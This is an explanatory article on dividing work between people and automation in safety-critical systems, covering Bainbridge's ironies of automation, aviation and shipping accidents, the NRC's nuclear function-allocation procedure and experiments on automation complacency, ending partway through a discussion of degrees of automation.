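# Dividing work between people and machines in safety-critical automation: function allocation, interface design, and combinations of the two

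## What is the dispute about dividing work between people and machines?

Automation is the use of a machine to do work that a person did or could do, such as holding an aircraft level or picking out a suspicious patch on a scan. In dangerous work, someone usually stays on to watch the machine and take over if it fails. People are not good at that job, partly because they have so little to do when the machine is reliable. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, disagree about the remedy. Some try to choose more carefully which functions go to people and which to machines, a practice they call function allocation. Others rely more on displays, controls and feedback to keep people effective alongside the automation (the design-based approach), and a few of them think that careful allocation cannot succeed.

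An airline pilot flying by hand compares the aircraft's actual path with the intended one, moves the controls, sees and feels the result, and corrects again. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, describes this as a control loop with a person inside it. When the autopilot takes over in cruise, the loop keeps running without the person. The pilot now supervises, watching the automated process and stepping in when it fails.

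In February 1985, a China Airlines 747 was near the end of a long flight from Taipei when its outer right engine lost power. This pulled the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot kept correcting to the left. The only signs of this available to the pilot were a control wheel turned to the left, a slight sideslip and a falling speed, according to Sheridan and Nadler (2006) in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*. The pilot had his hands off the wheel while he looked for the cause of the trouble, and he noticed none of these signs. When the autopilot could correct no further, the 747 rolled over and fell 31,500 feet before the pilot regained control at 9,500 feet and landed at San Francisco.

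A pilot holding that wheel would have had to turn it further and further left, and would almost certainly have noticed. In their summary, Sheridan and Nadler attribute the event to fatigue, boredom, forgotten training and a lack of instrument indications. These causes cover most of the dispute, since the boredom came from the job the pilot was given and the missing indications were a fault in the cockpit's design.

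### Some terms

The pilot had lost situation awareness, which is knowledge of a process's current state, what that state means and what is likely to happen next. In a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) distinguishes failing to notice that something is wrong from failing to understand what is wrong, and uses the China Airlines flight as an example of failing to notice.

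Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it has usually worked. The term suggests laziness, which is a bit unfair. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey.

Automation bias means following an automated recommendation, or missing a problem that the automation did not flag, despite other available evidence. The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which Lee and Seppelt recount in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, is a good example. The ship lost its satellite positioning signal, and its navigation system fell back on estimating position from speed and heading. The electronic chart still showed the ship on its intended course. The crew followed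 the chart for more than 24 hours as the ship drifted many miles off course, and they discounted lights on the shore and the changed colour of shoal water before the ship ran aground.

Researchers distinguish automation bias from complacency in different ways. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separate them by the type of machine error, with wrong advice triggering automation bias and missing advice revealing complacency. Under the broader definition, missing a problem because no alarm sounded can count as either. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* plausibly showed both, since they believed a wrong chart and failed to check whether it still had a signal.

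### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known account of why supervision is so hard is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. The paper is mainly about process plants, and it uses "irony" strictly, to mean circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

Designers who regard operators as unreliable and inefficient will try to remove them from the system, but designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Designers can also automate only the tasks they can work out how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody chose as suitable for a person and that few designers have thought about supporting. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further and treats the variability of human performance as an asset without which few of the field's usual remedies,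 including automation, would work.

The tasks left to people include monitoring the automation and taking over from it, which requires skills that fade without practice. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced process operators brought a plant's output smoothly to a new level in a few actions, while inexperienced operators made it oscillate around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced again. Such a person cannot easily tell whether a strange response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Takeovers happen when something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

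Knowledge fades as well. People retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching does not replace that experience. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from a computer in a hurry doesn't have time to do this. Bainbridge also reports a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

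In 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice blocked its airspeed sensors, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disengaged. The magazine Flying reported the French investigators' finding that the pilots were "completely surprised". According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot had training in flying the jet by hand at high altitude. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, their inputs had taken the aircraft outside its safe flight limits. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. All 228 people on board died. The accident fits the part of Bainbridge's argument about skill. Complacency hardly explains it, because the autopilot's disconnection was obvious. The accident also shows that a loud and accurate warning may not help a crew who cannot make sense of it.

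Monitoring is another problem. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happened for more than about half an hour. A designer can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working, and the operator will not watch it closely if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Some plants make operators keep a written log to force them to look, but Bainbridge comments that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

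One of Bainbridge's ironies applies even to a perfectly alert operator. If a computer makes a decision faster than a person can, and takes more factors into account, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. But the designer brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for this decision, so it is unclear which the operator should believe when the two disagree. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task".

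The paper reviews other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own, so it is best read as an argument about how these difficulties fit together, not as a measure of how large each one is in a given control room. Bainbridge suggested remedies such as a short spell of manual control in each shift, practice on simulators, automatic shutdown where shutting down costs little, and automation whose failures are obvious. Several of these become more expensive as the automation improves, and the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

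### Two approaches

The central question in function allocation is who does what. If the trouble begins when people are left with an arbitrary set of tasks, the natural response is to assign tasks deliberately. For the 747, that means asking whether the autopilot should have corrected for a failed engine, and how far it should have gone before returning control to the pilots. The oldest tool of this approach, the Fitts list of 1951, compares what people and machines each do better. Another option is to separate duties so completely that nobody has to watch a machine.

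The design-based approach starts from the question "how do they work together?" Norman, who argued for it early and forcefully, offers a thought experiment. Suppose the captain of the 747 had handed control to a first officer instead of an autopilot. To the captain, the two arrangements look alike, since someone or something else is flying in both. But a first officer who had to keep turning the wheel further would probably have said so, and the captain would have looked for the reason. Norman concludes that the lack of continual feedback was at fault, not the automation itself. A 1979 commuter aircraft crash on Cape Cod supports this, because feedback failed there with no automation involved. The captain became incapacitated during the approach, and the first officer did not realise it because the captain rarely answered callouts anyway.

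The thought experiment explains what went wrong more persuasively than how to fix it. As Norman points out, the information was in the cockpit, because the autopilot physically turned the wheel, but nothing drew attention to it. Adding alarms makes matters worse when there are many of them and they are unreliable, and crews could also learn to ignore an autopilot that reports too often. Norman wrote in 1989 that designers did not yet know how to present feedback properly.

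The two approaches are less opposed than they can sound. Norman thought that either improving the automation or removing some of it might make operations better, and removing automation is a decision about allocation. Lee and Seppelt's handbook chapter presents both function allocation and enhanced feedback as strategies a designer can use. Bainbridge supports both camps. Bainbridge calls the Fitts approach "no longer sufficient" because it ignores how people and computers fit together and how operators keep up their skill and motivation, but also endorses the point that a person must know which tasks the computer is handling, and how. Otherwise, the same problems arise as in a human team with no clear allocation of responsibility.

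The main dispute is over a stronger position, which Dekker and Woods (2002) take in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*. They argue that Fitts-style allocation methods cannot make progress because they rely on the substitution assumption, which holds that a machine can replace a person at one function while the rest of the work stays the same. They would instead ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

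### Three claims that people run together

Arguments for the design-based approach tend to slide between three claims:

1. Good design can *reduce* complacency and the harm it does.
2. Good design can *eliminate* complacency.
3. Function allocation is unnecessary, or impossible.

The easiest claim to believe is that design can reduce the harm. In 1972 the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 were busy with a faulty landing-gear light over Florida and did not realise that the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude. The aircraft descended slowly into the Everglades. Sheridan and Nadler report that most autopilots now give an audible or visual alert when they disconnect, and sometimes the pilot has to silence it. These alerts are a clear improvement, but they would have done little for the China Airlines crew, whose autopilot was still engaged and making large corrections.

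Wickens describes an experiment in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that advised them how to keep aircraft apart. After a run of correct advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would bring an aircraft into conflict with another one. Half of the participants had an extra display showing the aircraft's altitudes from the side, and they coped much better with this first failure. Wickens concludes that such transparency, meaning an interface that shows what the automation is doing and why, can "soften the fall", or reduce the harm from a failure. The experiment measured how well people resolved conflicts and how much they knew about the traffic, so the better results do not show that anyone checked the aid as often as they should have.

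Eliminating complacency is much harder than reducing the harm it does, because people would have to keep checking a machine adequately after months or years in which it has hardly ever been wrong. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983, when computer-generated displays were new, that operators will not watch a screen that shows the correct values if the computer is very unlikely to fail. Improving the display does not help operators who have stopped looking at it. A display might draw their attention back at the right moment, so eliminating complacency may be possible, but success at reducing the harm is weak evidence that it is.

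The claim about allocation combines two claims, that it is unnecessary and that it is impossible. Even if design completely eliminated complacency, there would still be other reasons to allocate functions carefully, including the fading of skill and the speed at which computers decide. Whether allocation is impossible depends on whether automation changes the surrounding work so much that no one can sensibly divide it beforehand, and this could be true however well or badly displays work. "Impossible" is also ambiguous, because predicting the results of a division of work is different from choosing one. A list of what people and machines do best may not predict how a job will turn out, but whoever installs an autopilot still decides that it will do some things and the pilot will do others.

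### What hangs on the answer

Hardly anyone in this dispute wants to remove the automation. Norman notes that accident rates fell as high-technology controls spread through aviation, and that people usually credit the controls for this. The dispute is about how to deal with the failures that remain. If design can eliminate complacency, an airline or a hospital can automate as much as it likes, keep one person watching, and spend its money on the interface. If design only reduces complacency, that person may still miss a failure, so someone has to change the watcher's job or make sure that safety does not depend on it.

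The answer also affects who takes the blame. Sheridan and Nadler reviewed 37 failures in aviation, shipping, industry and elsewhere, and in almost every case they blamed poor design of the combined human and machine system more than random breakdowns or human failure. Air France and Airbus blamed the crew for the loss of flight 447, and a French court acquitted both companies in 2023. In May 2026 the Paris appeals court reversed that decision and convicted them of involuntary manslaughter, as AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reported. Airbus said it would appeal. According to Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026), prosecutors concentrated on poor training and a failure to follow up earlier incidents, so the verdict does not support either allocation or interface design over the other.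 But the presiding judge faulted the lower court for overlooking "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred", a chain that began long before the autopilot switched off.

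## How does function allocation decide who does what?

The simplest way to allocate functions is to take them one at a time and give each to whichever does it better, a person or a machine. In later methods, designers break a function into parts, decide how much authority the machine should have over each part, and then check whether a person can do the job that remains. The nuclear industry has one of the most detailed of these methods.

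### The Fitts list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors wrote a report on research for a future air traffic control system. In one chapter they asked how to divide responsibility between people and machines, and listed 11 statements about which does what better. Engineers often call this approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The table paraphrases the list as reprinted in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011). The last column gives a rough judgement of how well each statement holds in 2026.

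| Ability | Better in 1951 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | People | Overtaken, by better sensors more than by AI |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | People | Largely overtaken, though AI still makes some mistakes that people would not |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | People | Partly overtaken, more in software than in physical work |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | People | Largely overtaken |
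| Reasoning inductively | People | Largely overtaken where there are plenty of data |
| Exercising judgement | People | Partly overtaken, and the most disputed |
| Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely | Machines | Still machines |
| Doing repetitive, routine tasks | Machines | Still machines |
| Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely | Machines | Still machines, with an exception for trained AI models |
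| Reasoning deductively, including computation | Machines | Still machines |
| Doing many different things at once | Machines | Still machines |

The exception matters because "machine" now covers very different systems. A conventional controller gives the same output for the same input and can wipe its memory. A large language model may answer the same question differently each time, and its developers cannot easily remove a single fact it learned in training. Anyone who assigns a routine task to a machine for its consistency should check that the particular machine is consistent.

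Fitts and colleagues presented the list cautiously. They wrote that people "appear to surpass present-day machines" in some respects, and warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do. They also recognised that cost, training, and maintaining skills and equipment might affect who should do what. Many engineers took the list more literally, as a rule for automating whatever a machine does better. De Winter and Dodou, who defend the list as a theory of automation, cite a 1997 review reporting that practitioners still used it or its variants more than any other allocation technique.

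Taken literally, the rule now leads to automating nearly everything, because machines can match people at much of what the list says people do better. It also compares people and machines on one function at a time, so it leaves out the added job of supervising the automation. The captain of the China Airlines 747 had that job, and the list would not have helped a designer decide whether a tired pilot could do it.

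### Stages and levels

All-or-nothing choices are too coarse for most automation. The air traffic aid that Wickens described, for example, recommended manoeuvres but left the controller to act on them. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens deal with such cases by dividing a function into four stages:

1. acquiring information,
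2. analysing it,
3. deciding what to do,
4. carrying out the decision.

Each stage can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. For decisions, the model uses a ten-point scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 4 it suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At level 10 it decides and acts without involving the person. On this model, the 747's autopilot was highly automated at every stage of keeping the wings level, since it sensed the roll, calculated a correction and turned the wheel without needing anyone's approval.

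To choose a level of automation, designers first consider how it is likely to affect a person's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. If the result looks bad, they change the level at one or more stages and go through the criteria again. Researchers have since measured some of these effects by comparing degrees of automation, which combine the stages that are automated with how much authority the automation has at each.

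The model clearly improves on the list, because a designer can automate the sensing and leave the decision to a person. But it does not provide a way to weigh one criterion against another. Automating a decision might reduce an operator's workload but also make the operator less aware of the process, and the designer still has to judge which matters more.

### The nuclear procedure

In 1979 and 1980 the consultancy BioTechnology, Inc. studied how the US military bought complex systems. Defence regulations required designers to allocate functions, but the consultants found no case in which anyone had allocated control functions in an orderly way across a whole system. The firm then developed a procedure for nuclear control rooms, which *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983) describes step by step. The US Nuclear Regulatory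 Commission (NRC) draws on this work in NUREG-0711, the guide its staff use to review the human factors of a proposed plant. The current revision dates from 2012.

Designers first identify the functions a nuclear power plant must perform to protect the public and generate power. Those that protect the public are safety functions, such as controlling the nuclear reaction and removing heat from the reactor. Designers often describe these without saying which equipment or people will perform them, which keeps the allocation open. They then break each function down into particular systems, components and human actions. For each high-level function, they also specify how to tell when it is needed, whether it is working, and when it can stop.

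A small team of engineers and human factors specialists then takes the functions one by one. They first ask whether automation is mandatory. Pulliam and colleagues give four grounds for saying yes:

- the working conditions are too dangerous for people,
- the task is beyond human ability, for example because it requires too fast a response,
- the law requires automation,
- safety policy requires the function to start without waiting for an operator.

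If a function must be automated, the team asks whether this is feasible, given the available technology, the cost, the development time and the reliability required. If it is not, the designers have to redefine the function, split it up or find another engineering solution. The team also asks whether a person must perform the function. The law or a labour agreement may require this, and people must in any case keep basic control over what the plant produces and when it starts and stops.

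Most of the difficulty is in allocating the remaining functions. For these, Pulliam and colleagues rate people and machines separately, unlike the Fitts list. Both are good at sorting objects slowly by size, and both are poor at weighing many competing values, so a weakness in one does not imply a strength in the other. If one is clearly better, the team assigns it the function. If both are acceptable, the team can decide on other grounds, such as cost or crew preference. The team can also divide a function, for example by having a machine monitor and sort the data while a person decides what to do.

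Two further steps deal with the leftover work that worried Bainbridge. First, the team can give operators tasks that a machine could do equally well, because the operators are already "present and paid for" and the work keeps them in touch with the plant. These tasks must not be demeaning or too difficult. Second, the team reconsiders functions it has already automated and may hand some back if the operators would otherwise lose track of what is happening.

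The NRC guide describes the possible results as five levels:

- manual control,
- shared operation, in which the machine does some parts and people do others,
- operation by consent, in which automation takes control when people direct it to, under close supervision,
- operation by exception, in which the machine runs by itself except in specified situations that require human action,
- fully automatic operation.

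The guide favours automation for very fast, repetitive or precise work. It favours people for functions that need human knowledge and judgement, and also for work that would keep them aware of the plant or prevent boredom. An operator may therefore get a function that a machine would do slightly better.

The allocation is still only a hypothesis. In a later step, the team applies six tests to the human job that has emerged:

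1. Can people sense, decide and respond as the functions require?
2. Can they do so given fatigue, stress, the length of shifts and the conditions of work?
3. Is the balance of cost between equipment and people acceptable?
4. Are the crew size, training, procedures and supervision adequate?
5. Will operators have enough information and activity to understand the state of the plant?
6. Is the job satisfying enough?

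The team checks the functions individually and then together, since an operator may manage any one of them but not all of them during an emergency. The NRC guide likewise requires applicants to count the work of monitoring automation, detecting its failures and taking over from it. If a function fails a test, the designers revise the engineering, the allocation, the crew arrangements or how they divided the function, and the team tests it again. The NRC expects plants to keep the analysis up to date until they are decommissioned.

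The fifth test covers much of the design-based approach. Pulliam and colleagues shared Bainbridge's worry about operators who only monitor, and did not expect good displays alone to solve it. They therefore wanted systems that would supply the right data and also require the operator to interact with them. Function allocation, at least in its nuclear form, thus considers how people and machines work together as well as which tasks each should do. The 1983 report includes a preliminary trial of a version for existing control rooms, but it does not compare plants designed with and without the procedure, so it does not show whether the procedure produces safer plants.

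### The water level in a steam generator

In a pressurised-water reactor, hot water from the reactor flows through tubes inside a steam generator and boils the separate supply of water around them. The steam drives a turbine. A valve controls the flow of fresh water, called feedwater, into the steam generator. If the water level in the steam generator falls too low, the generator cannot remove enough heat from the reactor. If the level rises too high, water can reach the turbine and damage it.

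The water level in a steam generator is hard to control by hand. When the turbine draws more steam, the pressure drops and the bubbles in the water expand, so the level rises briefly even though the generator is losing water. An operator who trusted the gauge would start to close the feedwater valve when it needed to open.

The safety function here is removing heat from the reactor, which includes keeping the water level within limits. The table shows a plausible first allocation to illustrate the method. It does not describe a particular plant.

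| Function | Is automation mandatory? | First allocation | What the operator still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing the level | Yes, because the sensors have to work continuously in heat and radiation | Machine | Questions readings that disagree |
| Diagnosing an unexpected change | No, and some faults require knowledge of the whole plant | Shared: the machine compares readings and raises alarms, and the operator decides on the cause | Looks for the cause and chooses a response |
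| Controlling the feedwater valve | No, but a machine is better at frequent small corrections and can allow for the misleading gauge | Machine, with a manual override | Watches the controller and takes over if it fails |
| Shutting down the reactor if the level is too low | Yes, because safety should not depend on an operator reacting in time | Machine | Shuts the reactor down by hand if the automatic system fails |

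All four functions can be automated to this extent, and each choice looks sensible on its own. Together, though, the choices create a problem for the operator. The operator watches a controller hold the level steady for months at a time, then has to diagnose a rare fault and perhaps control the valve by hand.

Suppose a feedwater pipe develops a small leak just before the steam generator. The water level starts to fall, so the controller opens the valve wider, and the level returns to normal. An operator who checks only the level will miss the leak, which shows up as more water going in than steam coming out. When the valve can open no further, the level falls again, and the operator has to deal with a problem that has been growing for some time. The 747's autopilot similarly masked the loss of an engine.

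Pulliam and colleagues describe a similar failure in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the reactor's own cooling water under pressure. An automatic controller makes up for a small loss of coolant by drawing on reserves. The operators may not notice the loss until an alarm sounds, and may then try to increase the flow from the reserves without realising they are already empty.

The first allocation therefore fails the fifth test, and the team has several ways to revise it:

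- They could add a display that compares the flow of feedwater with the flow of steam, and an alarm for an unusually large correction.
- They could limit the controller's authority, so that it has to alert the operator before it opens the valve beyond a certain point.
- They could have operators control the level by hand from time to time, which would preserve their skill but might cause more unnecessary shutdowns.

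The display changes the interface, the limit changes the allocation, and the practice changes the operator's job. The team can choose more than one of these under the procedure.

The team also has to decide who has authority over each task and who is responsible for it. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) distinguishes responsibility for a task from the authority to take it over or hand it to someone else. The operator in this example might be responsible for the water level all day while the controller does nearly all the work. This is reasonable only if the operator can tell when to step in.

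### Price's objection

To choose properly between those revisions, the team would want to know how often operators would miss the leak under each one, but nobody can look this up for a plant that does not exist yet. Price, who helped create the nuclear procedure and published an article on function allocation in 1985, is associated with the objection that allocation methods need human performance data that do not exist. The same objection to earlier methods already appears in the 1983 report. Several of those methods had promising features, but most either never became usable tools or depended on large collections of human performance data that nobody had gathered.

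The objection also applies to the 1983 procedure. Pulliam and colleagues put no numbers on their ratings of people and machines, because both ratings combine too many factors to measure. Instead, they rely on experts to estimate what an unbuilt plant will demand, what its future crew will be able to do, and where the limits of human performance lie. During the first allocation, the team should need only a few minutes for each function, and the chair settles any disagreement. Two competent teams could easily reach different answers.

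This lack of data is a serious weakness, but it affects some decisions much more than others. A team can decide without a large database that a person should not stand beside a radioactive pipe reading a gauge, or that a shutdown needed within seconds should be automatic. The data matter most for diagnosis, monitoring and taking over, where people and machines are both plausible choices and a mistake may be dangerous. Interface designers need much the same data to know whether a new display will work, so abandoning function allocation would not remove the problem.

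### The 2025 review

The technical basis for the NRC's guidance on function allocation dates from 1983. Five members of the NRC's staff reviewed later research to look for better methods and see whether it justified an update (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role*). They searched three databases using 64 keywords and found 8,729 sources after removing duplicates. After screening these by title, abstract and full text and following up the references, they had 123 sources.

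About 39% of these used qualitative methods, which describe and justify possible allocations without relying on measurements. Another 24% used quantitative methods, such as simulations or measures of human performance, and 27% combined the two. The remaining 10% did not specify a method. Quantitative methods were not significantly newer than qualitative ones, so the field has not simply moved from expert judgement to measurement since 1983.

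To keep the work manageable, Dickerson and colleagues left out the results of any keyword search that returned more than 1,000, and they give "function allocation" and "levels of automation" as examples of topics that broad. Following up references recovered 44 sources but may have missed others. They also excluded research on driving because they considered it too different from controlling a nuclear plant. The percentages are best treated as a rough picture of the literature. They don't show which methods work best, and Dickerson and colleagues do not call any of the three categories good or bad.

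The sources mostly recommended moderate automation, around levels 5 and 6 on the ten-point scale, and many favoured dynamic allocation, which moves functions between person and machine during operation. Nearly all those that discussed keeping people involved recommended that humans retain authority over decisions. Dickerson and colleagues argue that this is because machines cannot yet develop and exercise judgement and expertise. That reason has weakened as AI has taken on more expert work, and much of the literature they reviewed is decades old. The harm a wrong decision can cause and the need for someone to answer for it are stronger reasons to keep a person in charge.

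Their case for updating the guidance rests more on changes in the plants than on the percentages. AI can now do some tasks that designers used to reserve for people, and some automation can do more or less depending on the operator's workload. Earlier research had found that the NRC's guidance was insufficient for reviewing important features of such systems, including what triggers a change and how the operator's role shifts. Many new reactor designs also depend less on both operators and conventional automation for safety.

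Dickerson and colleagues also offer a partial answer to Price. Researchers have built simplified control room simulators that are cheap enough to test many allocations, and a companion computer model can generate large amounts of simulated human performance data. Researchers can use many participants who are not trained operators if they concentrate on tasks that need practised skills or rule-following. This should help with routine control, but it will help less with diagnosing an unfamiliar fault, which requires expertise. A short simulator session also cannot easily reproduce the effect of watching a reliable controller for years.

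### Letting physics do the work

Designers can rely on a reactor's physical properties or on passive equipment for a safety function, instead of assigning it to a person or a computer. Some reactors have inherent safety characteristics, meaning physical properties that remove a hazard. In large water-cooled reactors, for example, the nuclear reaction slows down as the temperature rises, which prevents a runaway reaction and gives operators more time. Passive safety features are engineered to use natural forces such as gravity. A designer might arrange pipes so that hot water rises and cooler water takes its place, which cools the reactor without a pump.

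Dickerson and colleagues show how this changes an allocation, using a broken steam generator tube as an example. The automatic system shuts the reactor down, or the operator does if that fails. The operator then follows a procedure to isolate the damaged steam generator, though automation could take over some of those steps. Meanwhile, natural circulation cools the reactor, and the operator only has to check that it is working. The categories are a little unsettled, since they treat natural circulation as a passive feature in one place and an inherent characteristic in another.

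Passive features are an attractive way to avoid depending on an alert supervisor, but people can still defeat them. A maintenance worker might leave a valve closed or reinstall a part incorrectly, which could stop the cooling water from circulating. Some responsibility has moved from control room operators to the people who design, build and maintain the plant. Pulliam and colleagues similarly argued that when operators cannot fully control an automatic safety system, a human is still in control, namely whoever designed it.

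US regulations now explicitly cover these options. 10 CFR Part 53 is a new, voluntary alternative to the existing licensing rules for commercial reactors, and it includes designs not cooled by ordinary water. Applicants who use it must explain how they assign safety functions to human action, automation, and active and passive safety features, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. An active feature needs an outside source of power, force or control signals, such as an electric pump. The NRC affirmed the final version on 25 March 2026, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), and it took effect on 29 April, according to the NRC's summary of the rule.

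## Why do people stop checking reliable machines, and does more automation make it worse?

An operator could miss the small feedwater leak for reasons that have little to do with complacency. Some supervisory jobs exceed human capacity, such as checking a much faster computer's decisions in real time. In other cases the operator could make the check but is busy with something else, or glances at a gauge that has not moved for weeks without registering the reading. The operator may also trust the machine too much, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* trusted their chart, or may notice the problem at once but lack the skill to deal with it.

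Complacency, or checking too little, is a problem of both attention and trust. Limited capacity and fading skill are separate problems, and so are many lapses of attention, such as missing an alarm because of a phone call. They also need different remedies, because an hour of manual control each week might preserve an operator's skill without making them check the gauge more often the rest of the week.

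Saying that people check "too little" implies that there is a right amount of checking. Each check takes time, so it is worth making only if the chance of catching a failure, multiplied by the harm this would prevent, outweighs the benefit of using that time for something else. If a machine starts to fail a tenth as often, each check is about a tenth as likely to catch a failure, and people should probably check less. An operator who checks less as a machine improves may therefore be behaving sensibly, and one missed failure does not prove complacency. To show that people check too little, researchers need a benchmark for how much they should check.

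### The first experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

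After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were doing much worse than those whose automation varied. They caught about 33% of the routine's failures, compared with about 82% for the other group. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. So the participants were able to see the failures, but missed them when other work competed for their attention and they had no reason to expect the automation's performance to change.

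The study compared constant with varying reliability, and the constant condition included a machine that missed a lot. The result is therefore narrower than the claim people often cite it to prove, that operators stop checking reliable machines. Even the better machine failed far more often than a feedwater controller that holds the water level steady for months. A machine that almost never fails would probably lull people at least as much, because it gives them even fewer reminders to check, but that is an extrapolation.

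Laboratory experiments may also understate the problem, because most stage several failures in one session, and people who miss the first tend to get better at catching later ones. An operator in a real control room may face only one failure in an entire career.

The result for monitoring alone came from half-hour sessions, which is about as long as people in Bainbridge's vigilance studies could keep watching a quiet source. It therefore doesn't show that an operator with nothing else to do would stay alert for longer. Removing an operator's other tasks may end the competition for attention but cause boredom.

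### Experts, practice and teams

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. This makes sense if complacency comes from experience of a machine that works, because an operator who practises with a reliable machine gets more evidence that it is reliable.

Practice with a machine that fails might be more useful, since it gives people experience of failure that they otherwise lack. There is some evidence that experiencing an automation failure in training changes how people later behave with the automation. It is hard to make that lesson last over the following months, when the real machine works correctly.

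Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic about automation bias. They found that neither training nor instructions prevent it, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. These findings count against two simple remedies, telling people to double-check and adding a second person. A second person who reads the same wrong recommendation does not give an independent opinion. The claim that training "cannot prevent" the bias is strong, but it leaves open whether training could make such errors less frequent.

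### When worse checking is still safer

Even if people check a better machine less, the combination of person and machine may become safer. The number of failures that nobody catches depends on how often the machine fails as well as on how often people notice:

uncaught failures = number of operations × failure rate × (1 − share caught)

The figures below are invented, but the 80% and 30% shares are close to those in the 1993 experiments. Each row covers 10,000 operations.

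| Machine | Failures | Share caught | Uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 1 time in 100 | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Fails 1 time in 1,000 | 10 | 30% | 7 |
| Fails 1 time in 100, with closer checking | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| Fails 1 time in 200 | 50 | 30% | 35 |

The machine that fails 1 time in 1,000 leaves 7 uncaught failures, while the one that fails ten times as often leaves 20, even though people watch the more reliable machine much less well. The less reliable machine would leave fewer uncaught failures only if people caught more than 93% of its failures. At 95%, for example, it would leave 5. If nobody watched the more reliable machine at all, it would leave 10 uncaught failures, and people would have to catch more than 90% of the less reliable machine's failures for it to leave fewer.

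A small improvement in a machine's reliability can do harm if people become less vigilant. If the failure rate halves from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, but the share of failures people catch drops from 80% to 30%, uncaught failures rise from 20 to 35 per 10,000 cases. With that loss of vigilance, the failure rate has to fall by a factor of more than 3.5 to reduce uncaught failures.

The calculation treats all uncaught failures as equally harmful, which is often wrong. A machine that handles all the ordinary cases may fail only in the strange ones, where recovery is hardest. If each uncaught failure of the better machine did three times as much damage, its 7 would be equivalent to 21, slightly more than the worse machine's 20. Better checking would still help, since catching 80% of the better machine's failures instead of 30% would cut the uncaught ones from 7 to 2.

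A recent argument about Tesla shows how easily people confuse poor checking with poor safety. De Winter and Eisma wrote in 2024 that the company had ignored research on automation's bad effects without any sign of a significant increase in fatal accidents. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) objects that this overlooks recalls by the US road safety regulator. Neither point is much evidence about complacency. Drivers could check the automation far too little while it prevented enough other crashes to keep deaths level, and we can't tell from a recall how many of the system's errors drivers failed to catch. Calculating that number requires the automation's error rate and the share of errors that drivers correct, as in the table.

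### More automation, not just better automation

Reliability is how often a machine gets its task right, whereas the degree of automation is how much of the task it does. A system that only highlights two aircraft on a collision course has a lower degree of automation than one that also chooses a manoeuvre, even if both are right equally often.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They were testing what Wickens calls the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The hypothesis is that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails, because the person has become less involved in the task and knows less about its current state.

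Few of the original experiments reported the size of their effects in a usable form, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by results. Two conditions tied if the difference between their results was not statistically significant. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the rankings agree on every pair of conditions and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

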